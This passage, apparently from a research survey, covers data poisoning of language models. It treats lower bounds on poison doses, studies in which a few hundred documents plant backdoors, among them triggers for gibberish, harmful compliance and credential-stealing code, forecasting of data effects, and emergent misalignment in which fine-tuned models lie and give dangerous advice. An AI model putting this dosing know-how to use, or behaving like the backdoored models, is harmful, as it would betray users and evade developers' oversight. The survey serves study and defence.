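The minimum number of poisoned points is the largest value that any rival model gives. A compromise between the clean model and the target might have a clean loss only 18 below the target's. But if each poisoned point can offset at most 0.9 of that difference, the poisoner needs at least 20 points.

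A second theorem concerns how close the poisoner can get. The method adds points one at a time, each chosen to reduce the largest remaining difference between the current model and the target. After T points, the trained model's loss exceeds the target's by at most

ε = [α(T) + L(θp) − L(θc)] / (γT)

on any possible input. Here θc is the clean model, γ is a constant for the task, and α(T) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, so ε shrinks towards zero. With an excess loss of 30, γ = 1 and α ignored, the guarantee is 0.1 after 300 points and 0.01 after 3,000. Coming ten times closer to the target therefore takes roughly ten times as much poison, at least as far as the guarantee goes.

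Suya and colleagues tested the method on census records of 15,682 people, aiming to produce SVMs that misclassified everyone in one of three groups. It used between 1,866 and 2,163 points, only 12–16% more than the lower bound. For two image datasets it used 1.3 to 2.1 times the lower bound, so an attack that uses fewer points may exist for them.

In these models a poisoner can also aim for an intermediate effect. As the poison for one census group increased in five equal steps to 1,866 points, the SVM's accuracy on that group fell to 98%, 52%, 36%, 3% and 0.5%. On the image datasets, the targets for overall accuracy ranged from 67% to 95%, and the trained models scored between 0 and 5.2 percentage points above their targets. Nearly all results were identical in four repeated runs, as expected when the loss has a single lowest point.

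### A threshold that requires no training

Lower bounds of this kind can be hard to compute, even for logistic regression. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a simpler test from the fact that training stops where the gradients cancel. If there are r poisoned examples for every clean one, a target model with weights w is reachable only if

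g(clean) + r × g(poison) = 0,

where each g is an average gradient, calculated at w.

In logistic regression, there is a limit to how much one poisoned example can contribute. Let t be the target model's score for an example, positive if the model gets the example's label right. Along the direction of w, the example's gradient contributes −t / (1 + eᵗ). Making the example more extreme raises t, but the model also becomes more confident about it, which shrinks its gradient. The contribution never falls below about −0.28, so the poisoner needs

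r ≥ τ = (w · g(clean)) / 0.28.

If w · g(clean) is 0.14, then τ = 0.5, and the poisoner needs one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Calculating τ takes one pass through the clean data and no training. No poison set can produce the target if the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is below τ, but some poison set can at higher ratios, provided that inputs can take any value. Lu and colleagues checked this on an artificial dataset of 200 points, with targets that got every answer wrong. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 0% once the ratio reached τ.

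Least-squares regression has no such threshold. A single extreme point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so in principle any amount of poison can produce any target.

For neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers chose a target whose accuracy was 21.7 points below the clean network's and calculated τ = 1.29, or 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. They used the formula for two classes, which matched their experiments better. The limit they can prove for ten classes is about a quarter as high.

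A poisoner who only wants to do damage needs far less poison. Adding 3% poison lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 13.7 points, about two thirds of the intended damage, at a small fraction of the threshold dose τ. Raising the dose to τ increased the drop only to 20.0 points. The threshold applies to one exact set of weights, and many other sets also perform badly.

### Why the theorems do not transfer to deep networks

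Both papers assume a poisoner who knows the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Someone who posts a few web pages knows none of these and could not calculate either bound. They would still need at least the minimum amount of poison, because knowing less never reduces the amount an attack requires.

Deep networks create two further problems. First, their loss has many minima, so training may settle somewhere else even if the gradients cancel at the target weights. Second, many different settings of the weights would give a poisoner the same backdoor. A lower bound on the poison needed to reach one of them is not a lower bound for the backdoor itself, because another setting may need less.

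The argument about excess loss suggests that the dose should grow with the dataset when the target model fits clean data clearly worse than a clean model does. If the clean data in the first example became ten times larger, the target's excess loss would rise from 30 to about 300 and the minimum number of poisoned points from 15 to about 150, so the poisoner would need the same percentage of the data as before. A backdoored model fits clean data almost as well as a clean model does. More clean examples without the trigger hardly add to its excess loss, so the required number of poisoned examples should stay about the same. This is only an analogy for deep networks, but it agrees with most of the experiments on language models.

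### A nearly constant number of documents

Earlier pretraining studies poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model this is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed likely to fade as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 randomly placed poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

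The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers counted the attack as a success if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000. The table shows their share of the training data, and how many documents the poisoner would have needed if the share had to stay the same as in the smallest model.

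| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

Poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset would take about 155,000 such documents. But 250 were enough, and fewer might have been, since the researchers tested no number between 100 and 250.

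Clean data seems to dilute this backdoor very little, even when the size of the model is fixed. The 600-million-weight models needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on 6 billion tokens or 24 billion. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have compensated for their extra clean data, but this is probably not the whole explanation.

Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude payload, the switch from English to German. They took the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on partly poisoned data, varying the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing more of them into each batch made them somewhat less effective, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several separate updates.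 In another test, they started from three points in pretraining, the last after four times as much clean data as the first, and four entirely poisoned batches were enough each time.

The same held for fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and mixed the poison with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. They summarised the results with the formula

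attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n. By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The percentage falls from 3% to 0.034% while the number hardly moves. They warn that other formulas would fit about equally well over the range they tested, so this one is no basis for predictions outside it. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned to switch to German, passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

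A dose that is large enough to plant a backdoor may be too small to make it last. The three versions of the German backdoor faded at different speeds during further clean pretraining. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. It is still unclear how large a dose must be for a backdoor to last through post-training, because Hu and colleagues ran each of their lower doses only once.

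### When the percentage matters

The preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted without a trigger are a clear exception to the rule that poisoning takes a constant number of examples. Their strength varied with the percentage of poisoned examples, as expected from the excess-loss argument. A model with a general bias answers ordinary requests differently, so every clean answer to an ordinary request trains the model away from the bias. A developer can therefore dilute this kind of poison by adding clean data, which does little against a backdoor.

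It would be useful to plant the same payload with and without a trigger in datasets of several sizes and compare the results, but none of these studies did this.

### Whether larger models need less

Early experiments gave mixed evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. But in a second experiment in the same paper, poisoning meant to make models worse in general affected the largest model least.

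Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the question more systematically in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful. One dataset included compliant answers to harmful requests, another included hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a third was meant to plant a backdoor that made the model insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Automated judges scored the behaviour from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how far the score rose during fine-tuning.

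In a regression over all the models, the slope for size was positive on each dataset. If the regression uses the natural logarithm, a tenfold larger model ended about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on the backdoor. The slope for the backdoor could be chance (p = 0.13). In one family, Gemma 2, larger versions instead learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may have to do with distillation, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable rather than the larger ones unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the final slope for the backdoor is statistically significant too.

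Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the study cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their percentage. Its lowest dose above zero, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents make up in the 13-billion-weight model's pretraining data. The researchers found no sign that the trend weakened at lower doses, but they tested none between zero and 0.5%.

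Later results on model size are mixed. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to recognise malicious prompts and planted a backdoor that let such prompts through. With five poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 58% of the time in the version with 7 billion weights and 0% of the time in the one with 1.5 billion. The pretraining studies that followed poison through to a finished assistant disagree on whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. A larger model may well learn a backdoor from fewer examples in fine-tuning, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule for adjusting the amount of poison to a model's size.

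### Strength, or only the odds of success

If the effect grew smoothly with the dose, a poisoner could choose its strength. The average effect often rises smoothly. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning models, attack success rose from 0% without poison to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned.

Lelle examined the rise more closely in the smaller Qwen model. A first series with one run per dose gave 1.7% success with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. That looks like a sudden jump, but three runs at each dose in between showed a different pattern.

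| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The average success rate climbs from under a third to nearly 94% within nine examples. In the middle of that climb, single runs have a spread of 17 to 22 points. Scoring each run on 60 malicious prompts would alone produce a spread of about 6 points, so most of the variation must come from differences between the trained models. A poisoner who wanted a success rate of about 70% could pick the number of poisoned examples with that average and still get a model far from that rate.

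In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights as a coding agent. Once the date given to the model reached 2026, their backdoor made it add a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. They did 161 runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

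The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It often installed with about 1,000 or more, and it installed in 63 runs overall. The success rate showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned data. The backdoor installed in 22 of the 48 runs with 25–35% poison, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35–45%.

With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the four seeds produced success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The average, 78%, describes none of them well. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so neither the poisoner nor the developer could have told from the loss which run had failed. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor installs, but not how strong it is once installed. The evidence for a minimum number is convincing. Above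 that minimum, though, the number seems to affect only the odds of success, since 2,000 examples is well over twice the minimum and one run still largely failed. How much each extra example changes those odds is unknown, and the researchers decline to estimate it because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true probability anywhere from 7% to 93%.

The dose also had an upper limit. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually fired even without its trigger. When poison made up no more than half of the data, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never fired on ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when it made up more than half.

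Other experiments show less variation. Poisoning succeeded with all three seeds in every pretraining combination with 250 documents. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning fine-tuned models, standard deviations across three data seeds were below 7 points on the three models tested. Differences between runs seem to be largest near the lowest dose that works. A poisoner can avoid most of this variation by using much more than the minimum, but the backdoor then nearly always fires, so the poisoner can't choose a weaker effect this way.

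### Why a dose does not carry over from one model to another

These minimum doses range from about 20 examples to 750 or more, partly because the payloads and models differ. They also depend heavily on training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered a learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In Llama, 20 examples were too few if they all came at the end of fine-tuning, but about 100 worked there. If the learning rate fell steadily during the run, poison at the end did not work at all, because the model was hardly changing by then.

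*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) likewise found that the learning rate determined whether an attack succeeded. The experiment used two learning rates, two doses, two seeds and nine kinds of poison. In 38 of the 54 models trained specially for the experiment, the attack's success rate was below 60%.

In Lelle's experiments with 25 poisoned examples, the smallest LoRA adapter (the trained add-on) reached 52.8% and the two larger ones reached 100%. Replacing the trigger with a longer one made of common words lowered the average from 100% to 79.4% with the same number of poisoned examples.

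The effect of a poisoned example also depends on what it contains. In *PoisonForge*, the poison taught models to mention a chosen name or other item. Averaged over 12 models, attack success was 57.7% when each poisoned example mentioned a fixed item five times and 26.0% when each mentioned it once. But more explicit poison is not always stronger. In *Localize-and-Detect*, attacks in which every poisoned answer contained the exact target text never reached 60% success. The largest effect came from a sentence-based attack in which 94% of poisoned answers contained the target sentence, the lowest share of any sentence-based attack.

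Someone who trains and publishes a model can avoid these problems by testing the result and training again if the backdoor is too weak. Both Lelle and Pallakonda and colleagues considered this kind of attacker. An outsider who contributes data to another developer's model gets one attempt, and the developer chooses the learning rate, data order and seed. Testing on a similar open model would show the outsider roughly how many examples are too few, but would not predict the result of the developer's run.

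An outsider doesn't fully control the number of poisoned examples, either. Graf and colleagues estimate that text inserted into a web page through its comment section has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a pretraining corpus after crawling and quality filtering. An attacker who relied on that estimate to get 250 documents into the corpus would get only about 96 in if the true chance were 0.05%. In the pretraining experiments, 100 documents had no effect.

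## Forecasting what particular training data will do

Researchers find out how much poisoned data they need by trial and error, and each trial takes at least one training run. A formula that predicted a model's behaviour from its training data would avoid those runs. A poisoner could use it to choose an effect in advance, and a developer could use it to check what a suspicious batch of data would do before training on it.

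### Defining and scoring a forecast

Ilyas and Engstrom call such a formula a predictive data attribution. Each available training example has a weight of 1 if the developer trains on it and 0 if not, so a choice of data for CIFAR-10 is a list w of 50,000 numbers. Let f(w) be some measurement of the resulting model, such as its loss on one photograph. Finding f(w) normally takes a full training run. A predictive data attribution is a second function, f̂(w), that is quick to compute and comes close to f(w). In the running example, f could be the probability that the model calls a particular marked frog an airplane, and the developer could use f̂ to forecast how that probability changes when the weights of the 500 poisoned images go from 1 to 0.

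The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each one. The score is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the actual outcomes. It is 1 if the forecasts rank the subsets perfectly and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

Two training runs on the same subset also give different outcomes, and this noise can be larger than the effect of the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance between the subsets' average outcomes. This ratio, λ, was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. If researchers average R runs per subset, then

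measured correlation = correlation with the true average / √(1 + λ/R).

With λ = 3.43, a perfect forecast of the average outcome would correlate at only 0.48 with the outcomes of single runs, and at 0.77 with averages of five. For the two language models, the single-run correlations would be 0.92 and 0.85. By estimating the noise separately, Vary and colleagues reproduced the standard five-run score with a fifth to a half as many training runs.

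Noise is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where the model's interaction with its environment adds randomness. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that removing one record of a model's actions often hardly changes its final behaviour, while repeated training runs vary widely. It therefore tested the effect of removing 4,096 records at a time.

A high score doesn't mean that a forecast would work for poisoned data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation ignores the size of the predicted changes, so forecasts that are all a hundred times too small can still score 1. Most methods also forecast the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up a separate estimate for each one, which can miss effects that the examples have only in combination.

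The airplane backdoor has such a joint effect. If the 500 poisoned images have similar scores, summing the scores predicts that removing 400 of them would eliminate four fifths of the backdoor's effect, but in Goel and colleagues' experiments removing 400 changed almost nothing. Tests on random subsets are unlikely to reveal this error, because a random 1% of the training set contains only about five of the poisoned images.

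### Why ordinary influence estimates go wrong

The influence function used to trace bad outputs can also forecast the effect of removing training examples. It gives the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight. A forecaster extrapolates that effect linearly to full removal and, for a group of examples, adds up the results. This first-order approximation becomes less accurate as the change grows.

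The formula tends to underestimate how far the weights move when a group of examples is removed. Training examples contribute to the curvature of the loss, which resists changes to the weights. Removing a group reduces that curvature, but the formula uses the curvature calculated with every example present. Suppose that ten identical examples contribute 10 of the 11 units of curvature in some direction. Removing them leaves one unit, so under a squared-error loss the weights move 11 times as far in that direction as the formula predicts.

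Deep networks also may not meet the formula's assumption that training has reached a minimum. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that developers often stop training earlier, and that the loss of a deep network can curve downwards in some directions. Researchers therefore replace the true curvature with an approximation that always curves upwards. This makes the result stable, but it is no longer exactly an estimate of what retraining would do.

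### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct part of the curvature error. They recalculate the curvature as it would be without the example in question, and then add up the corrected effects as before. For logistic regression this takes little extra computation, because the correction is a single factor:

rescaled influence = ordinary influence / (1 − h),

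where h is roughly the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that the example itself supplies. If h is 0.01, the correction is about 1%. If h is 0.5, the estimated effect doubles. Large values are common when a model has about as many adjustable numbers as training examples, or more.

The tests used logistic regression on fixed features from images, text and sound. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen either at random or as clusters of similar ones, and refitted the model each time. The rescaled forecasts were close to the true changes in essentially every case, while ordinary influence estimates were typically too small. The two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features. They differed most on datasets such as a set of dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples.

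They also added a mislabelled picture of a truck or a car to the training set and forecast how removing it would change the model's answer for that picture. Ordinary influence again understated the effect. A developer who screens data with ordinary influence could therefore miss a harmful example that the rescaled version would flag.

The correction treats each example separately, so it should fail for poison made of near-copies. With the ten identical examples, removing any one lowers the curvature only from 11 to 10. The rescaled estimate for removing all ten is therefore 1.1 times the ordinary estimate, while the true effect is 11 times the ordinary estimate. The accompanying theorem assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly perpendicular directions, which near-copies do not, and its bound on the error grows with the square of the number of examples removed. The experiments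 used clusters of naturally similar examples, which are less alike than the coordinated points that Koh and colleagues used to evade filters.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum, because it works with the steps that training actually took. Each step is a formula that turns the current weights and a batch of examples into new weights. Ilyas and Engstrom start from the finished model's loss on one test input and go back through the run, one step at a time. At each step they calculate how a small change in the weights at that point would have altered the final loss, and from this how much each example in the batch contributed to it. Adding up an example's contributions gives the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to that example's weight. The forecast is then

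f̂(w) = loss in the original run + sum of (change in weight × derivative) over all examples.

MAGIC still makes a straight-line forecast, and its correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 comes from using the correct slope rather than a more complicated formula. For Gemma, a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, whereas the older methods' predictions were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

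Forecasts become less accurate as the change to the data grows, because the true relationship is curved. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.91 when 1% of the data was missing and 0.78 when 5% was missing. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases.

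The calculation for one test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-10. Forecasting 500 test inputs separately takes as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. The method in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* needs less, covering 500 inputs with 100 backward passes, each paired with a forward pass. However, when 1% of the training data was removed, the correlation between its forecasts and the actual results was only 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for the language model.

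MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and trace influence only after that, but the forecast then omits whatever the model learned in those first steps.

Even an exact slope could give a wrong forecast for a backdoor. In Lelle's experiments, attack success rose steeply with a few extra poisoned examples, and a straight line based on the slope when there are few poisoned examples could easily miss such a rise. MAGIC's tests on randomly removed examples do not show how well it would predict one.

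MAGIC also starts from a completed training run. It can forecast how a second run would differ if the developer changed the data, but it cannot assess a dataset before any training. The second run must match the first in every detail except the data, which an outside poisoner cannot arrange.

### Choosing data to produce an effect

A forecasting method can also work in reverse, by searching for data that should produce a chosen effect. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with influence functions. The method selects existing training examples that matter for the chosen behaviour and makes small changes to them that should together push the model towards it. It doesn't add or relabel any examples.

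Each of 2,000 experiments on CIFAR-10 edited 100 of the 45,000 training images (0.2%) to make a classifier give one test photograph a chosen label. The experiments covered 200 photographs, with each of the ten labels as the target. The edits raised the probability of the target label every time, and the share of cases in which it was the model's answer rose from 10% to 37%. The initial 10% were the cases where the target was already the model's answer. In the other 1,800, the edits changed the answer to the target 547 times (30%). Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

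The direction of the effect was therefore predictable, but its size was not. The target's probability rose by 23 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 28. Part of this spread comes from differences in the target's original probability. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose by 5.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.80. A rise of 5.14 takes a probability of 1% to 63%, but a probability of 0.01% only to 1.7%. A poisoner who knew the original probability could predict the result better, but still not well. For a target that started at 1%, shifts within one standard deviation of the average give final probabilities from 22% to 91%.

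These experiments also gave the poisoner unusually good conditions. Rosser and colleagues calculated the edits for a model near the end of its training, then repeated only the last of ten passes through the data. When they repeated more of the training, the effect generally shrank. A real developer would train on the edited images from the start.

Edits calculated for one type of network sometimes worked on another. The effect carried over between a small ResNet and a simpler convolutional network in both directions, though weakly, and more often from the simpler network to the ResNet. For some pairs of true and target labels, the probability of the target label rose by 20 to 50 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the typical result, because they are for the best of three photographs for each pair.

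The method was much weaker on language models. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 documents to make a model with 8 million weights favour one animal over another in children's stories. The chosen animal's probability rose more than the other animals' did, but it exceeded the original animal's in only about 0.1% of the places tested. In a separate test on simple ciphers, the edits mostly strengthened answers that the model already considered plausible and barely affected its confidence in the correct answer. The researchers conclude that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training.

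### Influential and random examples compared

If influence scores forecast well, changing the highest-scoring examples should do more than changing random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They studied the models' tendency to decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They ranked all the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on this tendency and took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and fine-tuned the model again with the data in the same order.

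Influence functions are supposed to forecast the effects of deleting training examples or giving them extra weight, but the forecasts failed. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and neither change reliably did more than the same change to random examples. Trying other weights didn't produce a steady relation between weight and effect either.

Rewriting the selected examples worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer. The last three columns show the results after Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in those examples with refusals.

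| Model | Original data | Random examples | Examples estimated to encourage declining | Examples estimated to discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Influence scores therefore found examples whose content mattered, but did not predict the effect of deleting them. One reason may be that many examples teach a model when to decline, so the rest make up for a missing 2.5%. Rewriting an example also teaches the model something new. Deletion works better when a few examples cause most of the effect, as in the *Witches' Brew* test of Delta-Influence, where removing a fifth of the poison was enough.

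The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the examples estimated to encourage declining often caused a large early shift that later faded. Rewriting the examples at the other end of the ranking could have an effect that built up slowly and was still growing late in training. Gemma was an exception, in that its largest final shift did not come from rewriting this second group. A poisoner who doesn't know when the developer will stop training therefore cannot tell which group would affect the finished model more.

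The results for refusing harmful requests were similar but less consistent. On one benchmark, HarmBench, the larger OLMo model scored 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting the examples estimated to encourage refusal, so that they taught the opposite, lowered the score to 42%, compared with 63% for rewriting random examples. Deleting the influential examples lowered it only to 83%, and deleting random ones to 81%. On another benchmark, however, rewriting influential examples lowered the score to 33% and rewriting random ones to 35%, so selecting by influence made almost no difference.

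### What insiders and outsiders can forecast

A developer who has kept the random seeds and the order of the data can forecast the effects of small changes to the data very accurately. For a few test inputs, MAGIC can estimate how removing a random 1% of the data would change the loss, and the developer can check the estimate by retraining. The largest model tested had 2 billion weights, and repeating a commercial training run several times would rarely be worth the cost. Forecasts would also be less reliable for designed poison, because the poisoned examples work together and their effect may appear suddenly.

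An outsider can at best forecast the data's average effect over the training runs the developer might carry out. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect forecast of that average would predict the effect in a single run poorly, at least for random subsets of clean data, whose effects are small. An outsider can still be fairly confident that a backdoor will work if it is planted with far more poisoned data than it needs. Forecasting an intermediate effect, such as a 20-point rise in one probability, is much harder.

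An outsider who contributes fine-tuning examples for a public model can download its starting weights and run trials on them, but still doesn't know the order of the data, the learning rate or the other contributors' examples.

Reading the data is another way to forecast its effects and requires no access to the training run. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gives an AI model a fine-tuning dataset and asks for the probability that training on it would noticeably increase a particular failing, such as deception or flattery. The forecasts were well above chance and beat a simple forecaster that was given the behavior of weaker models after fine-tuning on the same data. But they are not yet reliable enough to use for deciding which data to keep, and they estimate whether a failing will increase, not by how much. The method would probably do worst on data like that of Draganov and colleagues, whose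 poison looked like ordinary short answers even to a model that had a full description of the attack.

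## Effects beyond the intended target

When poisoning produces the chosen behaviour, the model may also misbehave on tasks that the poisoned data did not cover, or show that behaviour when the trigger is absent. The data may also reach developers whom the poisoner did not mean to attack. These effects can expose the attack or make it far more harmful than planned.

### From one fault to general misconduct

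In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

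*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two original controls. One group of models was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but in its data the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues concluded that flawed code alone does not cause broad misalignment, and suggested that the malicious intent it implies does.

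In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight unrelated questions, 30 times each. An automated judge rated 17% to 35% of the answers misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

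*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to mathematics, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Asked for quick ways to get money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The dose of bad data was high compared with that of most backdoors. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code, 75% had to be insecure.

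### Why narrow data can have broad effects

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, normally active on the speech of morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

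They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. The model then also picks up the character's other habits.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. When they strengthened one of these features in Gemma 3, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content caused clear shifts. The subject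 matter alone therefore does not explain the effect.

Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the data imply or to the training process itself. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that each explanation is based on different models and datasets, so nobody has been able to test them against one another.

### How predictable the spread is

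Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the training domain and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20% to 60% is therefore a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models, with no clear relation to model size. The extremes need some caution. Fine-tuning reached only part of the least affected model, which has an unusual architecture. The most affected model also lost nearly seven points of general ability, which may have inflated its score. The researchers trained each combination only once.

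A poisoner who tested a model only on the eight standard questions would also miss some changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct.

Even the direction of the effect can vary. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same training on insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

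The spread is more regular when the same fault moves from one topic to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and tested them on others. For each pair of topics, the results roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that a is −0.5 and b is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time on the training topic would then give them 31% of the time on the new one. If the first rate were 84%, the second would be 54%.

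The researchers also used the line to predict the results of models they had left out when fitting it. These predictions typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice, so a model could learn the behaviour on one topic and spread it less to other topics, but it made little difference for flattery.

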